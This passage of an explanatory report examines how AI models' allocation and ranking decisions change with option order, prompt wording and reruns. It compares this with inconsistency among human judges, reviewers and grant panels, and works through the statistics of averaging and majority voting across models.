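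The order of the options tends to affect a model's answers more when the list is longer. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The tasks included classifying customers' requests. With four categories, the share of questions that OpenAI's decision service answered correctly in every tested order was 97.8% of its average accuracy. With 151 categories, it was only 44.2%. Part of the drop occurs because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, which gave the model 151 chances to make a mistake instead of four. None of the options were people, but a prompt with 151 applicants would have the same form.

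### Asking in both orders

With two candidates, an office can remove the effect of position by asking twice. Suppose a model chooses Ana over Ben with a probability of 70% when Ana comes first and 40% when she comes second. The average is 55%. It would be the same whichever order the office started with, because both orders are always included. If first place adds an amount *b* to a candidate's underlying probability *m*, and second place subtracts the same amount, the two cancel:

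((*m* + *b*) + (*m* − *b*)) / 2 = *m*.

Here *m* is 55% and *b* is 15 points. A model that always picks the first name chooses Ana 100% of the time when she is listed first and 0% when she is listed second, which averages to 50%. *Utility Engineering* used this averaging to treat such answers as ties, and the resulting estimates of the models' preferences better predicted choices that were not used to make them.

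Many services return only a choice, without probabilities. The office can then accept a result if the same person wins in both orders and treat a split as a tie, to be settled by a lottery or an official. If selection rates for first and second place differ by an average of 14 percentage points, as in Rozado's experiment, at least 14% of pairs would split. Some of those pairs would involve candidates of clearly different merit, which a lottery would ignore. Averaging the two orders also doesn't correct errors that the model makes in both.

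Averaging over every possible order soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. Three people can appear in six orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Liu and colleagues therefore tried averaging over a few random orders, using a model they had trained themselves. They measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every tested order. The gap was 10.4 percentage points with a single order per decision, 7.0 when each decision averaged two orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight.

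A method that takes less compute is to measure how much a model favours each position overall and subtract that from every answer. In the same tests, this widened the gap to 12.5 points, probably because the effect of position differs from question to question, so a single correction removes little of it and adds noise.

The most efficient remedy in these experiments was a change inside the model, called tree attention. The model processes each option together with the question but separately from the other options, so their order has no effect. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the researchers applied this to an already trained model, and did not fall when they trained the model that way from the start. An office that rents a commercial model can't make this change itself. It can compare applicants two at a time and ask about each pair in both orders, but the number of prompts grows quickly.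 Ten applicants form 45 pairs, so the office would need 90 prompts instead of one.

### The form of the answer

In the study of moral verdicts, moving the instructions or asking for the explanation before the verdict changed over a fifth of the verdicts, even though the story stayed the same. Removing the instructions cut the share of verdicts against the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%, as the replies shifted to sympathy and practical advice. Four reasoning models also changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall when the format changed.

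*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared asking models to choose one recipient with asking them to rank all the candidates, using real records of kidney donors and waiting patients in the United States. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro each considered 20 kidneys, with 15 medically suitable candidates per kidney. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients, and the order of the columns in the patient table made no difference.

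Asking for a single winner and asking for a full ranking could favour different groups. When the researchers removed blood type, height and weight from the records, Gemini chose fewer Black patients as its single winner but placed more of them high in its full rankings. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 20 kidneys and a high rank is not the same as first place. Even so, an audit of one format can't be relied on for the other.

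Murray and colleagues also asked the models whether particular kidneys suited particular patients. The correct answer depended on blood type and on limits for differences in height and weight. GPT-4o was right in 68.8% of trials when the prompt gave no criteria and in 88.0% when it listed them. Adding four worked examples to the criteria reduced this to 75.2%. The first improvement was to be expected, since the researchers marked the answers using the same criteria. The later fall is more troubling because the examples illustrated those criteria. When Claude was given the criteria, it stopped approving unsuitable pairs, but it approved only half of the suitable ones, down from 94%. All of these figures come from only 25 kidney-patient pairs.

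Limiting the length of a model's reasoning can change who benefits from its decisions. In Shi, Ma and colleagues' *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a language model distributed jobs among 12 smaller models over many rounds. Giving most jobs to the best performers was more efficient, producing more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them out was fairer. The fairness score was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it was 1 if every model got the same number of jobs. When the researchers restricted DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. An office might set such a limit only to save money, without expecting it to change how resources are divided among claimants.

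### Roles, rewards and hints

Shi and colleagues also tested prompts that offered a reward for an equal distribution or threatened a penalty for inequality. Each raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models. The reward lowered efficiency by about 7 points and the threat by about 6, from an average near 54. Both prompts made the operator's preference clear, so a change in the allocation was not necessarily a fault. But a manager who adds "this is very important to us" to a policy will probably change the allocations too.

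The described setting also matters. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared rewording a question with changing the context in which the model was supposedly working. Rewording produced a statistically significant shift in 10% of the tests, and changing the context did so in 37%. Some of the shift may be appropriate if the new context brings different duties, but it is a problem if two departments have the same policy and differ only in how they describe their assistant.

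A hint about the user's preference should not affect who gets treatment. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested this with a triage task in which a model decides which group of people to save. Without a hint, GPT-5.2 chose the young in 57% of answers. When the user preferred to save the young, this rose to between 79 and 94%, depending on the wording. When the user preferred to save the old, the model still chose the young more often than without a hint, in 63 to 78% of answers. Both increases occurred with the original hint and all ten rewordings. Testing only the hint that favored the young would have made the model appear to follow the user.

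*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models and found that hints of authority changed 10.9% of hiring decisions. Some of those changes may have been correct, because a credential can be good evidence of ability.

### Stable, sensitive to wording and wrong

A genetics study provides the clearest evidence that reruns can mislead. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of measurements and asked them to select genes from it, running each prompt ten times. Unlike most allocations, this task had a reference answer, calculated by a standard statistical program.

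The models' lists hardly changed between runs. In one task, which asked for the top 20 among borderline genes, each model repeated its own list in all ten runs, but only Gemini's matched the reference. GPT-5.2's list shared about five of its 20 genes with the reference, and Claude's shared none. In another task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table, which may mean that it had trouble reading the table.

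Riasat then asked each model for its top 20 genes, using two slightly different wordings. Judging by the overlap between the two lists, Claude kept all 20 genes, GPT-5.2 kept 17 and Gemini kept three. Claude was therefore the most consistent despite its errors elsewhere, and Gemini was the least consistent even though it had matched the reference in the borderline task.

Gemini's answers may have changed for a good reason. As Riasat acknowledges, one wording put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on effect size, so the tasks were not quite the same. An office could make a similar change to its instructions by accident. "Rank by urgency of need" and "rank by severity of need" look alike, but they favour different people if one applicant faces eviction tomorrow and another has slept rough for years.

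### Is the scoring to blame?

Some apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Scored by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, the small model Gemma-2 had an accuracy of 25 to 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model instead read the replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

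This objection applies to the insurance study, which took the probability of the first word as the model's judgment. Purushothama and colleagues checked that method by hand against written answers and preferred it, but their models might still have done better if allowed to explain their answers. The objection also applies to the 55% of moral verdicts that changed when there were no instructions. A model had to convert those free-form replies into verdicts, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed only 66% of the time. The other figures from that study are safer, because the models chose from fixed categories. The figures from Liu and colleagues are also safer, because they measured the probabilities that a decision model outputs.

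An influential early result also depends on how inconsistency was scored. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked models for advice in a wargame and compared the texts with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They report in their summary that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does, but their detailed results are milder. Rewording that fully preserved the meaning caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2, and less in GPT-4. Only larger changes, to the crisis, the countries or the model's role, had effects comparable to a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 in most models. Those changes could justify different advice, and two pieces of advice can differ in their details while recommending the same decision.

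Better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On a test of graduate-level science, this was true of only 52%. These figures cover 12 templates, so they cannot be compared with flip rates for a single rewording, but they show that individual answers can change even when accuracy stays almost constant.

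## Are human decision-makers more consistent?

A model that changes one decision in ten when someone rewords the prompt may still be more consistent than the officials who would otherwise decide. The same person may judge a case differently on another day, much as a model's answers vary between reruns, and two people may judge the same case differently, as two models may. Most human studies measure disagreement between people, which is usually larger than one person's inconsistency over time.

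### The same person, asked again

The closest human counterpart to a rerun test is in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people online which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained about 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to be hard, appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the positions of the two patients and the order of the facts to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

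In one hard pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but had waited only three years, had no dependants and was obese. Participants chose the first patient in 53% of answers.

The researchers ran the experiment twice and analysed participants who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. On the easy pairs, people made their usual choice in at least 99% of answers. On the hard pairs, they did so in 90 to 95% of answers in the first study and 86 to 88% in the second. At the second study's rates, a person's two answers to the same hard pair would differ about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

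Across easy and hard pairs, participants departed from their usual choice in 3.9% of answers in the first study and 6.9% in the second. The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested on kidney choices did so in 0.24% to 6.19% of answers. The comparison is rough because the human and model experiments used different patients, but it suggests that some models choose more consistently than people do.

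On the hard pairs, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds compared with six, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. The number of facts to weigh doesn't explain them either, because one easy pair differed in all five facts and still got the usual answer 99% of the time.

The best explanation was that people changed their answers on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each fact, then used those weights to score both patients. On the hard pairs, the closer the two scores were, the less stable the answers tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap and stability). This correlation may be somewhat inflated, because the answers to the repeated pairs were among those used to estimate the weights.

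The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair. In the second study, predictions from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while predictions for two different people agreed on 73%. People may therefore agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, although the true difference is probably larger than 7 percentage points because the predictions for different people drew on all their sessions and were less affected by estimation error. Even an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule had predictions that agreed on only 89% of pairs between sessions.

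These participants had nothing at stake and were not doctors, but professionals contradict themselves too. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a *Harvard Business Review* article, cites software developers whose estimates of the time needed for the same task differed by 71% between two days. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61. Collins, a blogger who checked the original research, puts the correlation at 0.63 and describes the 71% as a median, not an average.

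### Undecided people

People may sometimes change their answer because they are indifferent between the options. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without having changed their mind, though the result still matters to the patients.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether undecided people choose at random when they have to pick a patient. Two groups were given the same 15 choices about which patient should get a kidney. The 62 people in one group could answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%). The 60 people in the other group had to pick a patient.

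If undecided people chose at random, splitting the coin flips equally between the patients should reproduce the second group's results. That split would give the more popular patient in each pair 77% of the votes on average, but the second group gave that patient 83%, so many undecided people probably leaned towards one patient. McElfresh and colleagues suggest several other reasons for indecision, such as both patients having strong claims or each being better in some respects. A forced choice can therefore look like a firm preference when the person would rather have left the decision to chance.

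### Two people, one case

Managers tend to underestimate how much their staff disagree. Kahneman, Rosenfield and their co-authors ran "noise audits" at two financial firms, where about 70 employees of one and 50 of the other independently put a dollar value on the same few case files. The researchers expressed the difference between each pair of valuations as a percentage of the pair's average, so valuations of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5 to 10%, but the averages were 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else.

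Judges can also differ widely in how many applicants they accept. *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a study of US asylum cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. These are extremes, so they don't indicate how far two typical judges would differ.

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a large test of repeated selection. They sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees, each with several reviewers and a chair, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate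 would have differed on 35.1% of papers, so kappa was about 0.34. But on average, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

The 23.0% is probably a little low, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without them, the rate is 27%. An earlier NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, gave a similar result. Its two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

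Many of the disagreements were close calls. The organisers asked the chairs responsible for disputed papers what they thought of the other committee's decision. In 48% of responses, the chair described the paper as a borderline case with no real disagreement. The chair stood by the original decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions unanimously. Agreement was no better on the more selective choice of papers for special presentation. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

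Grant-making produces similar differences. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Applicants as reviewers*, studied 140 proposals that Germany's Volkswagen Foundation put through two procedures at once. In one, staff discarded about half, two panellists read each remaining proposal, and the panel discussed the best. In the other, applicants reviewed one another's proposals, each of which received about ten reviews. The panel selected 11 proposals and the applicants ten, but only three proposals were on both lists. Random selections of the same sizes would have shared 0.8 proposals on average.

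Part of that difference may come from the procedures themselves, so the researchers also tested the applicants' procedure alone by repeatedly drawing new sets of scores from the existing reviews. On average, 5.5 of the ten original winners won again. The number would probably have been lower with new reviewers, because the redrawn scores all came from the reviews that had selected those winners.

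### Why reviewers disagree

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The reliability of a single review, which is roughly the correlation to expect between two reviewers' scores, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. They had between 3.5 and 4.7 on average.

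Some reviewers may be stricter than others with every application, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call level noise. Reviewers may also react differently to particular applications (pattern noise) or judge differently from one day to the next (occasion noise). In the Norwegian data, correcting for general strictness reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. The study can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because that would require the same reviewer to score an application twice. Some of the disagreement may be useful, since reviewers with different expertise notice different things.

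In the St. Louis homelessness rankings, two runs of Llama-3-8B, a small model, correlated at 0.13 to 0.25, similar to the low agreement between two different reviewers in the Norwegian figures.

Some funders report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers of European research grants generally agreed closely, even before discussing the proposals. They suggest this was partly because most proposals were good. But similar scores don't guarantee a stable ranking. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest reliability, because its applications were so similar.

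### Stanford's shortlisting test

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, an undated blog post, compares an AI system with human reviewers of funding applications. The organisation receives over 70 initial proposals a year, and academics, practitioners and staff usually shortlist about 15. The AI system wrote background analyses of each proposal, then compared proposals in pairs more than a thousand times. Elo, a rating method from chess, turned the results into a ranking.

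Across more than 200 applications from four years, the system was as good as the human reviewers at identifying the proposals that the organisation eventually funded, although its shortlists differed slightly. Ranking a whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

Past funding decisions are a convenient benchmark, but they are not independent. They favour the human reviewers, because a proposal left off the shortlist would not normally have been funded. They could also favour the AI system if its literature searches found later work by past winners.

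The team hoped to make shortlisting more consistent, but it reports no test of whether a second tournament, a reworded prompt or another model would have produced the same shortlist. Elo may add variation because ratings change after each match, so the final ranking can depend on the order of matches. The system could therefore identify as many successful proposals as people do while selecting different ones on each run.

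### Which comparison fits which decision?

Retesting a model costs less than retesting people. At the reported price, Stanford Impact Labs could use a model to rank its whole pool ten times for about $2,000, less than the cost of one human round. NeurIPS had to recruit extra reviewers and chairs to have a tenth of its papers reviewed twice. People may also remember a case when they see it again, whereas a model has no access to its earlier answers unless the office provides them.

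Interviewed with Kahneman in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony argues that algorithms eliminate noise but may have a bias built in. The claim about noise is true of a fixed formula but less true of a language model, whose decision can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the candidates.

A consistent mistake by one model affects everyone it assesses. Suppose a housing office has ten officials, and one of them marks applicants down for clumsy English. If the office assigns cases at random, this affects about a tenth of the applicants with clumsy English, and they may do better with another official next time. If a single model makes the same mistake, it affects all of them every time they apply, as well as applicants at any other office that uses the model. Officials can share a prejudice too, so their errors don't always cancel out. But managers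 or a court can question them about a decision. In the humanities grants case, Fox could testify about what he had done, but not about how ChatGPT had interpreted DEI.

The right human baseline depends on who decides now.

| Who decides now | Human baseline | Matching test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides every case | That person's answers to repeated cases | Reruns, with harmless changes of order |
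| Any one of several officials | Decisions on the same case by two officials, on different days | Reruns using the prompts that different officials would write |
| A panel | Decisions by two separate panels on the same files | Reruns of the whole procedure, including any human review |
| A fixed points rule | The rule's own result, which does not vary | Departures from the rule |

For an asylum seeker whose case could go to any judge, the differences between judges matter more than whether each judge is consistent. Using a single model for every case could remove those differences, but the model might be as strict as the judge who admitted 5%. Where a panel decides, comparing the model with one reviewer would make the model look better than it should, because a panel already combines several opinions. If a points rule already gives each applicant the same score every time, human inconsistency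 elsewhere is not a reason to use a language model.

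## When does combining several decisions reduce variance?

The same arithmetic applies to a panel of reviewers and an ensemble of model outputs. Averaging does not remove errors that the individual decisions share, so the benefit depends on whether an office reruns one prompt, rewords it, or uses other models.

### Averaging scores

Suppose an office collects *n* scores for each applicant and ranks applicants by their average score. A score's error is how far it is above or below what the applicant should have received. So far, variance has meant the spread of one applicant's scores over repeated runs. Here it means the spread of errors across all applicants, because this also counts errors that are the same on every run. Let *s*² be this variance, and assume that it is equal for all *n* scores and that the errors of any two scores for the same applicant have a correlation of *r*.

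The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. With *n* scores, there are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Taking the average means dividing the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*²:

variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

If the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), averaging nine scores cuts the variance to a ninth and the typical error, its square root, to a third. If the errors are identical (*r* = 1), averaging changes nothing. For values of *r* in between, adding scores shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves *rs*² unchanged. With *s*² = 18 and *r* = 0.5, the variance is 10 with nine scores and 9.09 with a hundred, and it can't fall below 9 however many are added.

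In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to language models and add the square of any constant bias. They asked people and models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. Averaging more people's estimates reduced the error quickly at first and then hardly at all, as the formula predicts for correlated errors. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced the error only modestly, probably because the answers barely varied.

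A constant bias matters less in a ranking than in a single score. If every applicant's score is five points too low, everyone keeps the same rank and the same people get the places. The bias does matter if the cut-off is a fixed score, such as 70 points. Shared errors distort a ranking only if they affect some applicants more than others, as marking down clumsy English does.

Averaging also makes a ranking more stable, but slowly. If many applicants score close to the cut-off, the number of places that go to different applicants when the process is repeated is roughly proportional to how much a score typically changes. If scores change only because the model is rerun, averaging nine runs cuts the number of reallocated places to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to about a tenth.

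### Reruns, prompts or models?

Suppose the error in a score is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all models (variance 4), one specific to the model (4), one from the wording of the prompt (9), and one that changes with every rerun (1). The numbers are invented, but the small rerun variance is consistent with evidence that changing a prompt's format often alters more decisions than rerunning it. The table shows how much of each part's variance remains when an office averages nine answers.

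| Answers averaged | Shared | Model | Prompt | Rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single call | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Nine reruns of one prompt on one model | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0.11 | 17.1 |
| Nine prompts on one model | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| Nine models with a separate prompt each | 4 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.11 | 5.6 |

All three ensembles use nine calls, but the reruns remove only 5% of the error variance, while the nine models remove 69%. The formula gives the same totals because the correlation between two answers is the fraction of the variance they share. It is 17/18, or 0.94, for two reruns, 0.44 for two prompts on one model, and 0.22 for two models with separate prompts. Even with unlimited models and prompts, the error variance can't fall below the shared component of 4.

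Using the same prompt for nine models could be a mistake. If the wording shifts all their decisions in the same direction, its full variance of 9 remains and the total variance is 13.6, which is worse than using nine prompts on one model. If the wording affects each model independently, the total is 5.6. An office that doesn't know which case applies can give each model a different wording, which still takes nine calls.

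An office with contracts for only three models could get most of the gain from using nine. Running each model with three prompts, all nine worded differently, would leave 6.4.

### Errors that cause no disagreement

The error that models share does not affect how much their scores differ. If nine models all overrate an applicant by two points, their scores differ from each other as much as they would without that error. The variance an office can observe among the scores has an expected value of *s*²(1 − *r*), which excludes the shared error.

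An office that judged accuracy by this spread would be most confident in the worst ensemble. In the example, the scores from nine reruns have a variance of only 1 among themselves. If the office treated them as independent estimates of the right score, it would expect their average to be off by about 0.3 points, but the typical error is 4.1 points. With nine models and separate prompts, the scores differ more, and the same calculation gives an expected error of 1.2 points. The typical error is actually 2.4 points, so the office would still be too confident, but by much less.

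An office can estimate the three parts of the error that vary if it tries several models, prompts and reruns on the same applications. It needs an outside standard, such as a points rule, to find the shared part.

### Bias, variance and covariance

The formula for equal scores is a special case of a more general result. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, worked out how the error of an average depends on its members. For a single case with a known right answer, the result is

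expected squared error = bias² + (1/*n*) × average variance + (1 − 1/*n*) × average covariance.

Bias is how far the ensemble's average output is from the right answer. The variance term measures how much each member's output varies around its own average, and the covariance term measures how much two members' outputs vary together. As *n* grows, the variance term approaches zero and the covariance term approaches its full size.

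What counts as bias depends on what the office varies. If it reruns one prompt on one model, the random parts of the answers are independent, so the covariance is zero and averaging shrinks only the variance term. The effects of the wording and of the model's tendencies are the same in every run, so they count as bias. If the office also draws the wording at random from a set of equivalent prompts, the effect of wording becomes part of the variance, and averaging reduces it too.

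Mixing models can reduce bias directly, because one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. According to a theorem in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023), an ensemble has the same bias as its members when they come from one family of models and differ only by chance. A mixed ensemble's bias (measured as a squared error) is smaller than its members' average bias whenever their typical outputs differ.

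A mixed ensemble can still be worse than its best member. In the earlier housing example, the right score was 70 and the two models' average scores were 70 and 60. Combining them gives an average of 65 and a squared bias of 25, half the members' average squared bias of 50. But the first model alone has no bias. Mixing protects an office that can't tell which model is better, but it loses some accuracy if the office could have found out.

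Wood and colleagues also trained ensembles of 30 decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, to predict house prices in California. A single tree of limited depth had a mean squared error of 0.47, while averaging 30 trees of unlimited depth gave an error of 0.30. Bias made up about 0.28 of that 0.30, so adding another tree could have reduced the error very little.

### Majority votes

When a model answers yes or no, an office can take the majority of several answers. The best-known result about such votes is a theorem that the mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when one of two options is correct, every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it, and the votes are independent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The majority's accuracy then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches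 100%.

Two voters added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both new voters side with the minority. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the new pair is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. When *p* is 0.6, this ratio is 1.5, so the larger group does better.

Nine independent votes that are each right with probability 0.6 give a correct majority 73% of the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that percentage further. A model with good overall accuracy may still be wrong more often than right about some types of application, and voting would then harm those applicants.

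The margin of a vote also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right when it leads by *d* votes as

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*).

If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right in 93.8% of cases overall, with ties settled by a coin toss. When they split 8–6, the majority is right in only 84.5% of cases. The formula uses only the size of the lead, so an 8–6 vote is no better evidence than two advisers who agree. It again assumes independent votes, so an office can't use it to calculate how confident to be in the result of a set of reruns.

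### Voting and close cases

Majority voting can also make a model's decisions more consistent, whether or not they are right. The effect depends on the probability that a single run returns yes. The table shows how often two single runs would differ, and how often two majority votes would, each taken over nine new runs.

| Probability of "yes" in one run | Two single runs differ | Two majorities of nine differ |
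|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 3.8% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 39% |

Voting over a few reruns nearly eliminates disagreement in clear cases but hardly reduces it in close ones. If a single run gives the more common answer with probability 0.6, it would take about a hundred votes per decision to bring the disagreement between repeated majority votes down to 4%. Applicants near the cut-off tend to be the close cases, so a small ensemble of reruns helps least where a changed answer is most likely to change who gets a place.

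For one-word answers, a single call at temperature zero normally gives the same result as a majority vote over hundreds of reruns, but it doesn't show how close the vote would have been. This may not hold for a model that reasons before answering, because choosing the most probable word at every step can lead to a conclusion that most randomly sampled lines of reasoning would not reach.

### When a file misleads every voter

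Models that never see each other's answers can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between voters who don't influence each other and votes that are statistically independent. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, so a witness who lies convincingly will mislead many of them. Similarly, models that assess the same applicant read the same file.

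Suppose 80% of applications are clear, and each model decides them correctly with probability 0.7. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the form leaves out the most important fact, and each model decides them correctly with probability 0.2. Each model is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the earlier example. If the votes are independent within each type, a majority of nine is right 72% of the time, only slightly less than the 73% for fully independent votes.

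The difference grows as the office adds models. With independent votes, accuracy would approach 100%, but here it can't exceed 80%, because a very large group gets every clear application right and every misleading one wrong. This matches a newer version of the jury theorem, in which the accuracy of a very large group depends on how often the evidence favors the correct answer.

Applicants with misleading files are worse off under a vote. A single model would decide one in five of these cases correctly, while a majority vote of nine would decide only one in fifty correctly. Overall accuracy still rises because voting helps the larger group of applicants with clear files.

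Condorcet's conditions are therefore hard to satisfy together. Votes are most plausibly independent within a group of files that mislead or inform the voters in the same way. But some of these groups will contain files that most voters get wrong. Across all files, voters may well be right more often than not, but their errors are then correlated.

### How many votes is an ensemble worth?

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the correlated votes actually cast. An average of *k* independent votes has a variance of *s*²/*k*. Setting this equal to *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*] gives

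effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation is positive, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however many votes the office collects.

| Error correlation *r* | Nine votes count as | A hundred votes count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the example with four parts of error, the nine reruns are worth 1.05 independent scores, the nine prompts 2.0 and the nine models 3.2. A correlation of 0.44 would produce the ratio in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 study of evaluation panels.

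In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models made predictions about shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By the formula, their three votes count as 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the votes had been independent. The 64.9% figure implies that a typical model was right about 60% of the time, so voting improved accuracy by practically nothing.

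The effective number describes variance exactly, but it is only a rough guide to accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to approximate how often a majority is right:

Φ((*p* − 1/2) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)),

where *N* is the effective number and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For nine independent votes at 0.6, the approximation gives 73%, which is correct. In the example with misleading files, any two votes have a correlation of 0.17 and nine count as 3.9. The approximation then gives 66%, although the majority is really right 72% of the time.

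The approximation can fail badly because a pairwise correlation doesn't show how the errors overlap. Suppose three models judge five applications and each gets three right. If all three are right about the same two applications, and each of the other three applications is judged correctly by a different model, the majority is right about only 40% of the applications, although each model is right about 60%. If instead two models are right about each of four applications and one is right about the fifth, the majority is right about 80%.

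Wood and colleagues call disagreement "good" diversity when the majority is right, because the vote corrects the dissenter's error, and "bad" diversity when the majority is wrong, because the vote discards the right answer. Averaging scores is safer in one respect, because the squared error of the average can never exceed the average squared error of the individual scores. Majority voting has no such guarantee, so an office can't assume that more disagreement among its models will improve its decisions.

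### Choosing members

Adding weak models can lower a group's accuracy. Suppose an office has one model that is right 80% of the time and adds two that are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right only 74% of the time. If the two added models were each right 70% of the time instead, the majority would be right 83% of the time. More votes help overrule errors, but weaker models make more errors, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

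When errors are correlated, though, a weaker model can be the better addition. Suppose an office averages its main model's scores, which have an error variance of 10, with those of one other model. Adding an equally accurate model whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with the main model's would reduce the variance to 9.5. Adding a weaker model with an error variance of 14 and a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to 6.6. The equally accurate model makes mostly the same errors as the main model, while the weaker model's errors are larger but often have the opposite sign. At that correlation, the weaker model would remain the better choice until its error variance reached about 25.

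Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study how to choose which language models to combine. They prove that when errors are independent, an office with a budget for *k* models should take the *k* most accurate ones. For correlated errors, they propose adding models one at a time, each time choosing the one whose answer provides the most information about the correct answer, given the answers already collected.

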